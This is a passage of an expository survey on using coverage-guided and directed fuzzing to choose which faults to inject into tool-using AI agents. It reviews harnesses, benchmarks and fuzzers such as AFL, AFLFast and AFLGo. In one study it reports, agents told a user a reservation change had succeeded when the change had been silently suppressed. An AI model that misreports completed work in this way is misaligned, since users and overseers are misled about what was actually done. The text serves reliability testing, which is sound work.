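# Coverage-Guided Fuzzing and Lineage-Driven Fault Injection as Models for Finding the Faults That Break AI Agents

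## Agents, faults and the problem of choosing which to inject

Fault injection means disturbing a system on purpose to see how it responds. Engineers have long used it on hardware, operating systems and networks, and more recently on AI agents, which are programs in which a language model acts through external tools. Choosing which fault to inject is hard because any system of realistic size has more possible faults than anyone has time to try. Software testers have developed two ways to choose. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the inputs that make a program run new code and builds the next inputs from them. Lineage-driven fault injection starts from a successful run and works back to the faults that could have prevented the success. Researchers developed both for conventional software, and how far either can guide a search for the faults that break agents is an open question.

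A tool-using agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a task in ordinary language, and at each turn it either writes a message or requests a tool call, such as a search or a booking. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark that runs agents under simulated production problems, defines a task as a tuple (d, S₀, T, v). Here d is the description in words, S₀ is the starting state of the environment, T is the set of available tools, and v is a verifier that compares the final state with the starting one and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

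For example, an agent that must send a customer a replacement part needs an address, which it can get from the orders service O or the customer database C, and a carrier, either courier P or courier Q. In a clean run, one with no injected fault, the agent asks O for the address and then books P. A sensible verifier would check that exactly one parcel is on its way to the customer's current address.

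The record of such a run is its trajectory, which contains the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' results, in order. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing tool that stores the tool's name, an identifier and optionally a preview of the arguments for each call, and groups calls by agent and phase of work. The clean trajectory of the replacement task would contain calls to O and P but not to C or Q, although the agent could have used those tools too.

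To inject faults, a tester puts a harness between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one called MCP-Injector for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface between agents and tool servers. The harness looks like a tool server to the agent and like an agent to the real server, so neither the agent nor the tools need modification. It reads each call and decides whether to disturb it. To disturb a call, it forwards the call and then alters, delays or withholds the reply. It also logs what it did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, attach a condition to each injection that names the task input and the call at which it should fire, so that they can compare a disturbed run with a clean run of the same input.

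### Faults, failures and attacks

A fault is a deliberate disturbance of the agent's environment, such as a timeout, an error reply, stale data or a reply that never arrives. A failure is a wrong final outcome. Either can occur without the other. If O times out and the agent turns to C, the part still arrives, and an agent can order the wrong part in a run with no faults. Papers differ in how they use these words. Iannillo and colleagues call a bad tool reply a failure because the tool server has failed to deliver what its client expects, but from the agent's point of view the same reply is a fault.

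Some faults produce a visible error and others are silent. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, suppressed a requested change to an airline reservation while the tool still reported success. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation back, but nothing prompts it to do so. In the replacement task, the equivalent fault is courier P confirming a booking that it never stored. Agents seem to cope much worse with silent faults than with visible errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations ten times on each of twelve fault types. Average passes were 8.6 to 10 out of ten for the four tool-execution faults, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for the four data-quality faults.

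The remaining four types in that test were security faults, in which an attacker chooses the content of a tool's reply to steer the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. MCP-Injector covers only operational faults, such as misconfiguration, brief outages and malformed output, which are not designed to steer the agent. Finding an attack is largely a search over wording, while finding a damaging operational fault is a search over which fault to inject, where and when.

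### The size of the search

Suppose the harness can inject one kind of fault at n points in a run. Each point either has the fault or does not, so there are 2ⁿ possible fault sets, including the empty one. The replacement task has four tools, so it has 16 sets if a fault on a tool affects every call to it. Ten points give 1,024 sets and twenty give 1,048,576. Iannillo and colleagues needed about 58 hours of agent execution for 1,350 runs, or about 2.6 minutes each. At that rate, trying every set for twenty points once would take about five years.

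Twenty points is not unusual. The multi-agent applications that Zhang and colleagues tested typically record between tens and a few hundred operations per run, though disturbing some of those operations would not be useful.

The count grows further when faults can differ in kind and timing. With k kinds of fault possible at each of n points, there are (k + 1)ⁿ sets, so four tools and four kinds (timeout, error, stale data, lost reply) give 5⁴ = 625. A fault schedule, the full plan of faults for one run, must also fix when each fault starts and how long it lasts. An agent that retries will have less trouble with a courier that is down for one call than with one that is down all day. We also can't know n in advance, because a fault changes what the agent does next. A timeout at O may lead to a call to C that no clean run contained, which adds a new place for a fault.

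Capping the number of faults per run reduces the number of sets to test. Allowing at most two faults among twenty points leaves 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 sets, which is few enough to run. But the cap relies on a guess that small sets are the ones that matter, and it doesn't help decide which of the 211 to try first.

### The parts of a feedback search

A search that learns from its own runs needs four parts. The proposer picks the next fault schedule. The runner replays the task from the same starting state under that schedule and records the trajectory. The signal is a measurement of the trajectory that the proposer can use to pick the next schedule. The oracle, such as Gupta's verifier v, decides whether the run succeeded.

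An oracle alone gives a search little guidance. As long as the agent succeeds, the oracle returns the same answer whether a schedule nearly broke the agent or had no effect on it. In the replacement task, a fault at O that sends the agent to C ends in success, just as the clean run did, but the trajectory now contains a call to C, which shows that the agent has a second way of finding an address. A signal is whatever turns that difference into guidance. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the signal is that a run did something no earlier run had done, while in lineage-driven fault injection it is the record of what the success depended on.

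A schedule that breaks the agent is useful for both testing and training. In testing, it serves as a bug report that the developer can replay before and after adding a retry or a read-back. In training, it gives the model a version of the task in which to practise recovering. Training depends more on a correct oracle than testing does, because a mistaken check can reward the wrong behaviour and the agent will learn it. Training also needs limits on which faults are allowed, since a task that no agent could complete under the schedule is poor practice.

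### How existing harnesses choose

ReliabilityBench, AgentChaos and MCP-Injector all have a proposer, a runner and an oracle, but none of them uses anything from one run's trajectory to choose the next fault.

ReliabilityBench injects faults at random. The harness has a fixed probability of replacing or altering the reply to each tool call. At the medium setting that probability is 17.5%, and on average 25% of the faults are timeouts, 25% temporary rate limits, 20% truncated replies, 15% changed data formats and 15% stale data. Gupta also tested single types of fault. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with only timeouts, 93.75% with only rate limits and 96.25% with the mixture, and Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm. However, each condition had only 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by four runs. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have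 since replaced, so the method is of more lasting interest than the percentages.

A constant fault rate per call also leaves many runs without a fault. Gupta's scheduling tasks took 2.1 tool calls on average, and at a rate of 17.5%, a run with two calls has a 0.825² = 68% chance of having no faults. The injector in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a similar design and a default rate of 20%, but its wrapper also simulates up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. As the pseudocode is written, only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls end in an error that the agent sees.

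AgentChaos, by Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun, Jieke Shi and colleagues, whose paper the software-engineering conference ASE 2026 has accepted, works from a fixed list of 65 entries. It alters the replies of the language model's API and leaves the tool servers alone. Of the 65 entries, 48 combine one of six types of fault (error, timeout, empty, truncated, garbled or wrongly structured reply) with one of two targets (the text or the tool-call part of the reply) and one of four timings. The rest are eight compound faults and nine set-ups that vary the position of the fault. The team defines the four timings on its project page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, as a single fault, a fault on every call, a 30% chance of a fault on each call, and a fault on each of the first three calls.

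The project reports that a fault on every call lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by up to 62.39 percentage points, with the largest drop in MapCoder, a pipeline of planner, coder and debugger. The position of a fault matters more for choosing which faults to inject, since a single early fault in pipeline systems cut that share by up to 83.87%. If so much depends on where a fault lands, using the same list for every agent and task will probably miss the sensitive place in many of them. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of grid, testing five applications on five inputs under ten fault types and a clean condition, for 275 runs in all.

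At the first tool call of a run, MCP-Injector uses a seeded random draw to pick a fault from a weighted table. The table has 18 entries, covering six fault types in permanent, intermittent and transient forms. To set the weights, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had a language model classify the problems reported in them. Across 25 tasks, two sizes of one open-weight model and three agent frameworks, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23.

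That is a large effect, but it comes mostly from one kind of situation. Permanent faults carry 91.3% of the weight, and a permanent fault hits every later call to any tool. In the replacement task, such a fault would disturb O, C, P and Q alike, so the run could hardly show whether the agent can switch between services. Rare entries almost never come up. A transient delay, with a weight of 1 in 13,824, has about a 3% chance of being drawn even once in the 450 faulted runs. Matching the frequency of reported incidents is a reasonable way to estimate how an agent would fare in ordinary use, though the team concedes that people report lasting problems more readily than fleeting ones. It is a poor way to find unusual combinations that break an agent.

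### How many runs one answer takes

An agent does not reliably behave the same way when a harness repeats a fault schedule. MCP-Injector's fault draws are deterministic given the seed and the history of tool calls, but its runs are not, because model serving is stochastic. He and colleagues describe two runs in which the same reservation change was suppressed. In one, the agent told the user that the flight had changed and only afterwards read the unchanged record; in the other, it read the record first and still made the same false claim. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system of cooperating software-writing agents, and found a mean slowdown of 48 times the delay but a median of about 14 times. A few very long runs must account for the gap, and some of them might have been long without the delay.

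One success under a fault therefore proves little. If a schedule breaks the agent in one run out of five, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.055 for 13 runs and 0.044 for 14. So a tester needs 14 straight successes to rule out a failure rate of one in five at the 5% level, 29 for a rate of one in ten, and 59 for one in twenty.

Most published tests repeat their runs far less than this. ReliabilityBench ran each configuration twice, and an agent that fails one time in five passes both runs 64% of the time. The figure is 51% with MCP-Injector's three seeds and still 11% with AgentCheck's ten runs. More repetition quickly makes a campaign large. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), an experiment on flipped bits in a model's weights, used 8 to 13 clean and 15 to 25 faulted runs for each of 218 tasks, or 6,814 runs in total.

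The clean runs in that count are also necessary, because Gupta's simpler type of agent passed only 87.5% of travel tasks with no faults injected. A travel run that fails under a fault may therefore have failed for another reason. The 5% level also applies to only one schedule at a time. If a hundred schedules each break the agent one time in five, four or five of them would go undetected after fourteen runs each.

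Clearing all 211 small fault sets over twenty points at fourteen runs each would take 2,954 runs for a single task, or more than five days at MCP-Injector's pace. Clearing a harmless schedule takes all fourteen runs, but a schedule that breaks the agent one time in five produces its first failure after five runs on average. The order in which a search tries its schedules therefore determines much of the number of runs it needs.

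## How a coverage-guided fuzzer chooses its next input

A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to another program and watches for crashes. The simplest fuzzers generate inputs at random and don't use the results to choose later ones. Coverage-guided fuzzing is also called greybox fuzzing, because the fuzzer gets some feedback from inside the program without analysing all of it. The best-known example is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013 and which many later fuzzers copied. Zalewski's account of how AFL works is on the site of its successor, AFL++, as *Technical Details*. The maintainers mark the page as outdated, but it still explains the basic loop well.

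### The loop

AFL starts with a queue of sample inputs (the corpus), such as a few small image files, or with an empty file if the tester has no samples. It takes an input from the queue, makes many altered copies (mutations) and runs the program on each one. It first works systematically, flipping bits in sequence, adding and subtracting small integers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as 0 or the largest integer. It then stacks random edits and splices inputs together. AFL makes these edits with almost no information about how the program uses the bytes it changes, so nearly all the guidance comes from which inputs it saves.

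When AFL compiles a program, it adds a few instructions that record edges, which are transitions from one block of code to the next. Each block has a random number. When the program enters a block, the added code XORs that block's number with the previous block's number and uses the result to pick a counter from a table of 65,536 one-byte counters. It adds one to that counter, then shifts the current block's number by one bit and stores it for the next XOR. Because of the shift, a jump from A to B uses a different counter from a jump from B to A. Two edges sometimes share a counter. Zalewski put the share of colliding edges at 0.75% for a program with 1,000 branches, 7% for 10,000 and 30% for 50,000. A larger table would have fewer collisions but take longer to read, and the fuzzer has to read the table after every run. At this size, reading it takes microseconds.

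AFL then sorts each count into one of eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It saves the input if the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, or if the count for a known edge falls in a new range for that edge. For example, a block that runs twice where it had only run once before counts as new behavior, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. AFL discards the remaining inputs unless they crash the program.

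Suppose AFL has already seen the runs A→B→C→D→E and A→B→C→A→E, and a new input produces A→B→C→A→B→C→A→B→C→D→E. The sequence is new, but each of its edges has occurred before, so a rule based on edges alone would discard the input. AFL also counts how often a run takes each edge, and it keeps this input because the run takes the edge from A to B three times, while the earlier runs each took it once. Saving every distinct sequence would be unworkable, since a single loop can produce a new sequence for each number of iterations. Under AFL's rule, the queue for most programs grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries. About 10–30% of these come from new edges and the rest from changed counts.

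Many saved inputs cover the same edges, so AFL also marks a smaller set as favourites. For each edge it finds the entry that scores best on speed and file size, and from these entries it chooses a set that still covers every edge seen so far. This set is usually five to ten times smaller than the queue. While it contains entries that AFL has not yet mutated, AFL skips 99% of the non-favourites.

Zalewski used GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes to text files, to test how much each part of the signal contributes. He gave the fuzzer a dummy text file and let it make one pass over its queue. The blind run in the table had a comparable number of execution cycles.

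| Guidance | Code blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only | 156 | 163 |
| None (blind fuzzing) | 228 | 265 |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges and new count ranges (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 |

In a second test he started from a valid list of changes and switched off the random edits. The gap was much smaller, with blind fuzzing reaching 1,409 edges and AFL reaching 2,040. Feedback seems to help most when the starting input is far from what the program expects, although he changed two things at once and tested only one program.

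### Why saving partial progress pays

*Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, 2016) illustrates the benefit of coverage guidance with a program that reads a four-character word and crashes only on "bad!". The program checks the characters in order through four nested conditions, reaching each one only if the previous character was right. Each character has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses whole words at random needs 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, tries on average.

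A coverage-guided fuzzer can satisfy the conditions one at a time. If it starts from a word with no correct letters, and each mutation replaces the character at one of the four positions, picked at random, with a random character, the chance of putting a "b" in the first position is 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1,024. The first word that begins with "b" takes a new edge, so the fuzzer saves it. If that word is "bill", the chance of putting an "a" in the second position is again 1/1,024, and mutations that replace the "b" do no harm because the fuzzer still has the saved copy. The four steps take 1,024 tries each on average, or 4,096 in total, about a million times fewer than blind guessing.

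Whether the fuzzer saves a partly correct input depends on how the programmer wrote the check. If the program compared all four characters in a single operation, "badx" and "zzzz" would take the same edges, and the fuzzer would save no partial matches on the way to the right word. A coverage signal can therefore guide a search only if it registers intermediate steps. To get past single-operation comparisons, testers often combine fuzzing with other methods, such as symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that satisfy a condition.

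### How much effort each saved input receives

The figure of 4,096 also assumes that the fuzzer mutates each saved word exactly the right number of times, but in practice that number is unknown. A rule called a power schedule sets how many mutations each input gets. AFL's schedule gives an input roughly the same large number every time its turn comes, often around 80,000. If AFL made 65,536 mutations of each of the four saved words, it would need 262,144 tries to find the crash, 64 times as many as necessary.

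Böhme and colleagues modelled the problem as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The states are paths through the program, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that mutating the saved input for path i produces an input that takes path j. Finding path j from that input takes 1/pᵢⱼ mutations on average, which gives the 1,024 in the example. Some paths receive most of the mutated inputs wherever the fuzzer starts. In an image library, for instance, most altered copies of a valid image take the path that rejects invalid files, as do nearly all altered copies of an invalid image. After the team ran AFL for ten minutes on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a program file, 30% of the discovered paths had received a single input, while 10% had received between 1,000 and 100,000.

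Their modified fuzzer, AFLFast, spends less on crowded paths and more on rare ones. It sets the number of mutations for the input on path i to

p(i) = min( (α(i)/β) · 2^s(i) / f(i), M ).

Here α(i) is AFL's own score for the input, based on its speed, coverage and age, and β is a constant greater than 1. The exponent s(i) is the number of times the fuzzer has already chosen the input, f(i) is the number of generated inputs that have taken path i, and M is an upper limit, about 160,000 in AFL. The number of mutations an input receives therefore starts small, doubles each time the fuzzer chooses it, and falls as more generated inputs take its path. Suppose the fuzzer has chosen two inputs ten times each, and α/β = 100 for both. If 50,000 generated inputs have taken the first one's path, it receives 100 × 1,024 / 50,000, or about two mutations. If four have taken the second one's path, it receives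 25,600. A variant called the cut-off exponential schedule drops the division by f(i) and skips an input while more than the average number of generated inputs have taken its path.

In eight 24-hour runs on nm, AFLFast found six previously unknown vulnerabilities about seven times faster than AFL on average, and three more that AFL never found. These times are better evidence than the AFLFast team's headline count of "unique crashes", because the 1,200 or more unique crashes analysed by hand were caused by nine vulnerabilities and three lesser bugs. A security team that entered the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for machines, compared the two fuzzers on its 150 benchmark programs and found AFLFast 19 times faster on average. In one run, though, AFL exposed four errors that AFLFast missed, while AFLFast exposed seven that AFL missed.

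*Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency* (Böhme, Manès and Cha, 2020) replaces these counts with Shannon's entropy, which measures how varied an input's behaviours are. Its schedule, Entropic, extends Google's fuzzer libFuzzer and gives more effort to inputs whose mutations have varied effects. The entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of behaviour i. Two behaviours with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 give H = 0.56, and two equally likely ones give 0.69. Entropic treats each feature, a branch together with a range of hit counts, as a behaviour. One run has many features, so Entropic rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

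The plain estimate of H is zero for an input that the fuzzer has never mutated, so such an input would never get a turn. Entropic avoids this by adding one to every count. For a saved input t,

Hᵗ = log(S + ΣYᵢ) − Σ(Yᵢ + 1) log(Yᵢ + 1) / (S + ΣYᵢ),

where S is the number of features discovered so far and Yᵢ is the number of t's mutations that had feature i. With four features, an untried input scores log 4 = 1.39. An input whose 96 mutations all hit the same feature scores 0.17, and one whose 96 mutations spread evenly over the four scores 1.39 again. The fuzzer picks inputs at random in proportion to their scores, so among these three the repetitive one gets about 6% of the turns and the others 47% each. Entropic counts only features that are rare overall, since features that nearly every run has made all the scores look alike.

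On 263 open-source programs, with six hours per run, Entropic covered more code than libFuzzer's original schedule on about 77% of them, and at least 10% more on about a quarter. Entropic has since become libFuzzer's default. However, it took about ten minutes to catch up with the original schedule, and the evaluation included only programs that ran more than 1,000 times a second, so catching up took at least 600,000 runs. Similarly, in AFLFast's comparison, a simple schedule that gave every input a small, constant number of mutations found crashes fastest at first but fell behind over 24 hours. Both results suggest that a search with a few hundred runs would gain little from such refinements. Both schedules also reward new behaviour anywhere in the program, whereas a tester who suspects a particular place can weight inputs by their distance to it.

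### Estimating what remains to be found

A fuzzer never reports that it has finished, so the tester needs some way of deciding when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took one from ecology, where researchers who sample insects in a rain forest want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate of that chance is

U ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. For a fuzzer, samples are runs and species are behaviours such as paths. To see why the formula works, take any one run and ask whether its behaviour would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The answer is yes exactly when no other run had that behaviour, and f₁ of the n runs meet that condition.

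Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours, AFL had made 63.6 million runs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them seen only once. The estimated chance that the next run would find a new path was 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million, so the next new path would take roughly 142,000 more runs, about a minute and a half at AFL's speed. After 24 hours and 124.8 million runs, 95 paths had been seen only once, so the next new path would take about 1.3 million runs, or 15 minutes. AFL displays only the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second, and would have wrongly suggested that new paths were becoming easier to find.

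The same counts give an estimate of the total number of paths. The Chao1 estimator adds about f₁² / 2f₂ unseen paths to those already found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. At 12 hours f₂ was 70, which gives 447² / 140, or 1,427 unseen paths, so AFL had found an estimated 77.6% of the total. At 24 hours the estimate was 97.9%, which implies a total of about 5,200, but AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. One likely reason for the underestimate is that these estimates treat runs as interchangeable, whereas each input a greybox fuzzer saves changes which inputs come next. Early in the same experiment, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of program statements five minutes later, but it covered 83.3%. The estimates also cover only what this fuzzer can produce from its starting files and its own mutations, so a different fuzzer might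 reach code that they leave out.

Later discoveries take far longer than early ones. The first 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo produced 4,944 paths, the next 12 about 150, and the remaining six days about 300. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found the same pattern in more than four CPU-years of runs of two fuzzers on almost 300 programs. Doubling the number of machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grows exponentially. If doubling the machines brought five extra bugs, for example, ten extra would need four times the machines and fifty extra about a thousand times. This happens because the fuzzer finds common behaviours first, and those that remain are rarer and rarer.

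### Whether coverage stands for bugs

Testers use coverage because bugs are too rare to guide a search. A fuzzer may run for a week without a crash, as Böhme's did on libjpeg-turbo, but it finds new edges all the time. A fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that no input reaches, so more coverage should mean more bugs found. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested this in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* by running ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours each. They found a very strong correlation between the amount of code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found.

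They argue, however, that anyone choosing the best fuzzer should check whether coverage and bug counts agree on which fuzzer is better, rather than how strongly they correlate. Suppose three fuzzers cover 10,000, 10,200 and 4,000 edges and find nine, eight and two bugs. The correlation is 0.99, but the second fuzzer covers the most edges and the first finds the most bugs. In their data the agreement was only moderate, and the fuzzer with the best coverage could be the worst at finding bugs. They also found that one-hour runs did not agree strongly with 23-hour runs, so a short trial may not reliably predict the results of a long campaign.

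In work from 2026 on FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, a ranking by coverage agreed with a ranking by bugs more strongly than a second, independent ranking by bugs did. Bug counts are small and depend heavily on luck, so some of the disagreement in 2022 was probably noise in those counts. This supports using coverage to compare fuzzers, but it doesn't show that a run with new coverage is closer to a bug than a run without it, which a search relies on when it decides which input to save. The evidence for that is more indirect. In results such as Zalewski's and AFLFast's, feedback or a better use of it led to more code or earlier bugs.

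### What the method takes for granted

Coverage-guided fuzzing needs a very large number of fast runs. AFL ran libjpeg-turbo about 1,470 times a second, and the 2023 version of the Entropic paper reports 10,000 to 100,000 runs a second for a set of standard test programs. To keep runs fast, AFL starts the program once and copies the waiting process for each input. It also stops any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual. At the 2.6 minutes per run that Iannillo and colleagues needed for their agents, the 4,096 tries of the "bad!" example would take more than a week, compared with about three seconds at AFL's libjpeg-turbo speed.

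The method also needs a program that does nearly the same thing each time it receives the same input. AFL credits every new edge to the input that produced it. If a program picked one of a thousand messages at random in each run, and each message had its own branch, AFL could save up to a thousand inputs only because each happened to be running when a new message came up. Those chance branches would also inflate f₁, so the Good–Turing estimate would predict discoveries that are useless to the tester. Multithreaded programs have a mild form of this problem, because the order in which threads run can change the table of edges. Fixing the fuzzer's random seed is not enough to make its campaigns repeatable, even under tightly controlled conditions. A tester can rerun an input to check that a new edge comes back, which takes a fuzzer milliseconds. With an agent, the same check would take several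 runs of minutes each for every candidate input.

The fuzzer also has to recognise a bug when it triggers one. Gordon Fraser, a software-testing researcher who wrote the foreword to the 2023 paper, points out that fuzzing copes with the lack of an oracle (a way to tell whether a program behaved correctly) by treating only crashes as bugs. A crash is easy to detect and means much the same in every program. Tools such as AddressSanitizer catch more bugs by stopping the program when it misuses memory, even if it would otherwise have kept running. But a program that returns a wrong answer and exits normally passes. An agent whose courier never stored the booking would also pass, unless the tester had written a check for that task.

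## Directing a fuzzer toward a chosen condition

Testers often care about one part of a program more than the rest. They may want to check lines a developer has just changed, or reproduce a crash when a user has sent only the stack trace (the list of functions active when the program crashed) and kept the input file private. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read a server's memory, was introduced by a change of about 500 lines to a library of almost half a million. Fuzzing the whole library to check those lines would waste most of the effort.

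Directed fuzzing tries to reach a chosen place in the program, the target, instead of covering as much of the program as possible. Most earlier directed tools used symbolic execution, which takes a long time on each input. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced AFLGo, a version of AFL that keeps AFL's speed. AFLGo still saves an input only if it covers something new. Distance to the target affects only the power schedule, which gives more mutations to inputs that come closer.

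### Measuring distance

The tester gives AFLGo one or more target lines. While compiling the program, AFLGo extracts a call graph, which records which functions call which, and a control-flow graph for each function, which records which blocks of code can follow which. It then calculates distances in three steps. The first gives each function n a distance

D(n) = 1 / Σₜ (1 / c(n,t)),

where the sum runs over the target functions t that n can reach, and c(n,t) is the number of calls on the shortest route to t. The paper calls this a harmonic mean, although a true harmonic mean would also multiply by the number of targets. A function one call from one target and three calls from another gets 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4, and a function two calls from each gets 1. An ordinary average would give both functions 2, so the formula favours being close to one target over being halfway to two.

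The second step gives each block m a distance B(m). A target block gets 0. A block that calls a function leading to a target gets ten times that function's D, or ten times the smallest D if it calls several. Any other block gets

B(m) = 1 / Σₖ (1 / (e(m,k) + B(k))),

where the sum runs over the blocks k in the same function that make such calls, and e(m,k) is the number of edges from m to k. The factor of ten makes a call count for more than a jump within a function. An early version of AFLGo joined all the functions into one large graph, which took several hours. Using D as an estimate of the rest of the route cut this to a few minutes.

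In the third step, the distance d(s) of an input s is the average of B(m) over the blocks that the input runs.

Suppose the main function of a small program starts with block A, which checks a file's header. If the header is bad, the program goes to block X, prints an error and stops. Otherwise it goes to block B, then stops at block Y if the file is empty or continues to block P if not. P calls a function named parse, which calls copy, which contains the target line. Since parse is one call from copy, P gets 10 × 1 = 10. B is one edge before P and gets 11, and A gets 12. X and Y have no route to the target, so they don't count toward a file's distance. A file with a bad header makes the program run A and X, so its distance is 12. An empty file with a good header makes it run A, B and Y, so its distance is (12 + 11) / 2 = 11.5, which is closer.

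AFLGo then rescales the distances so that the rescaled distance d̃ is 0 for the nearest saved input and 1 for the farthest. If the corpus held only these two files, d̃ would be 0 for the empty one and 1 for the bad one.

### From exploring to closing in

A fuzzer that spent everything on the nearest input from the start could get stuck, because the shortest route on the graph may depend on a condition that no input can satisfy. AFLGo therefore borrows from simulated annealing, a search method that tolerates poor candidates early and becomes stricter with time. Its "temperature" after time t is

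T = 20^(−t/tₓ),

which falls from 1 at the start to 0.05 at tₓ, a time that the tester sets. Each input gets a score p between 0 and 1, and AFLGo multiplies AFL's usual number of mutations by a factor f:

p = (1 − d̃)(1 − T) + 0.5T,  f = 2^(10p − 5).

At the start, p is 0.5 for every input and f is 1, so AFLGo behaves like AFL. Halfway to tₓ, the nearest input gets about 15 times as many mutations as AFL would give it, and the farthest gets about a fifteenth as many. At tₓ the factors are 27 and 1/27, and they level off at 32 and 1/32.

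### What the AFLGo experiments measured

AFLGo exposed Heartbleed in 19 minutes on average over 30 runs. Katch, a tool based on symbolic execution, didn't find it in 24 hours. Katch's own benchmark of code changes had 810 changed blocks that the existing tests didn't cover. AFLGo reached 223 of them on one processor core, Katch reached 198 on four cores, and together they reached 282. AFLGo also found 13 previously unreported bugs. It reproduced six of seven crashes from their stack traces, while the symbolic tool BugRedux reproduced two.

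These results compare a fast fuzzer with slow solvers, so they don't show how much the distance contributes. To measure this, Böhme and colleagues ran AFLGo and plain AFL 20 times each on ten known vulnerabilities, with a limit of eight hours and tₓ set to seven hours. AFLGo was faster on all three vulnerabilities in the image library LibPNG, taking 26 seconds compared with AFL's 4 minutes 34 seconds, 40 minutes compared with three hours, and 6 minutes compared with 18. Of the seven in Binutils, a set of tools for program files, AFLGo was 1.2 to 2.3 times faster on five and slower on two.

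The schedule can't explain the largest of these gains. After 26 seconds of a run with tₓ at seven hours, the formula gives the nearest input only 1% more mutations than AFL would. In the Heartbleed runs, with tₓ at 20 hours, the nearest input was getting only about 18% more at 19 minutes. Something else in AFLGo must have helped. *Hawkeye* (Chen, Xue et al., 2018) points out that AFLGo leaves out the systematic edits that AFL makes to each input before the random ones, and this omission may account for part of the difference.

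### Better distances and earlier stops

Chen and colleagues built the directed fuzzer Hawkeye to correct several weaknesses in AFLGo, including a bias toward short routes. In their example, function a can reach the target function T through e, or through b, c and d, and only the longer route causes a crash. Counting only calls, the distances to T are 2 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c, 1 for d, 1 for e and 0 for T. The crashing run averages (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 1.6, the harmless run through e averages 1, and a run that goes from a to e and then turns away from T averages 1.5. AFLGo favors lower averages, so it would give less fuzzing time to the crashing run than to one that never reaches T. In ten 24-hour trials on the real bug behind this example, neither AFL nor AFLGo reproduced the crash.

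Hawkeye multiplies 1 − d̃ by a second score, which measures the overlap between the functions a run executes and those that can lead to the target. It also traces calls through function pointers, which AFLGo's graphs leave out. This is a large gap, since more than half of the changed blocks in the Katch benchmark were reachable only through indirect calls or jumps. Once an input reaches the target, Hawkeye makes fewer large edits, which would probably divert it from the target. In its developers' tests, Hawkeye cut the time to expose one crash from about 3.5 hours to half an hour.

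Beacon saves time by stopping runs early when they cannot reach the target. *BEACON* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) found that in AFLGo's 24-hour runs on four vulnerabilities, more than 95% of the inputs could not reach the target. Beacon works backward from the target to conditions that any successful run must meet. In one example, the target requires a variable w to be above 10. Just before that check, the program either subtracts 15 from w or replaces w with 15 − w, depending on the branch, so the earlier value of w must be above 25 or below 5. Beacon inserts a check where the program first sets w and stops any run with a value from 5 to 25. The analysis is approximate, but it errs only by letting some runs continue that cannot reach the target. The team reports that Beacon cut off 83% of the paths and reproduced bugs 11.5 times faster on average than earlier directed fuzzers. *DAFL*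 (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) narrows the fuzzer's feedback by counting coverage only in code relevant to the target.

### Whether direction beats speed

The papers behind these tools mostly used AFLGo as their baseline, which is built on an old version of AFL. Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025), in *LIBAFLGO*, rebuilt AFLGo, Hawkeye and DAFL on LibAFL, a modern fuzzing library, and compared them with undirected LibAFL and with Beacon. They tested the fuzzers on 40 pairs of a real bug and a test program, giving each fuzzer 16 runs of 24 hours on each pair. They also counted compile time, which most earlier comparisons had left out even though a directed fuzzer usually has to recompile the program for every new target.

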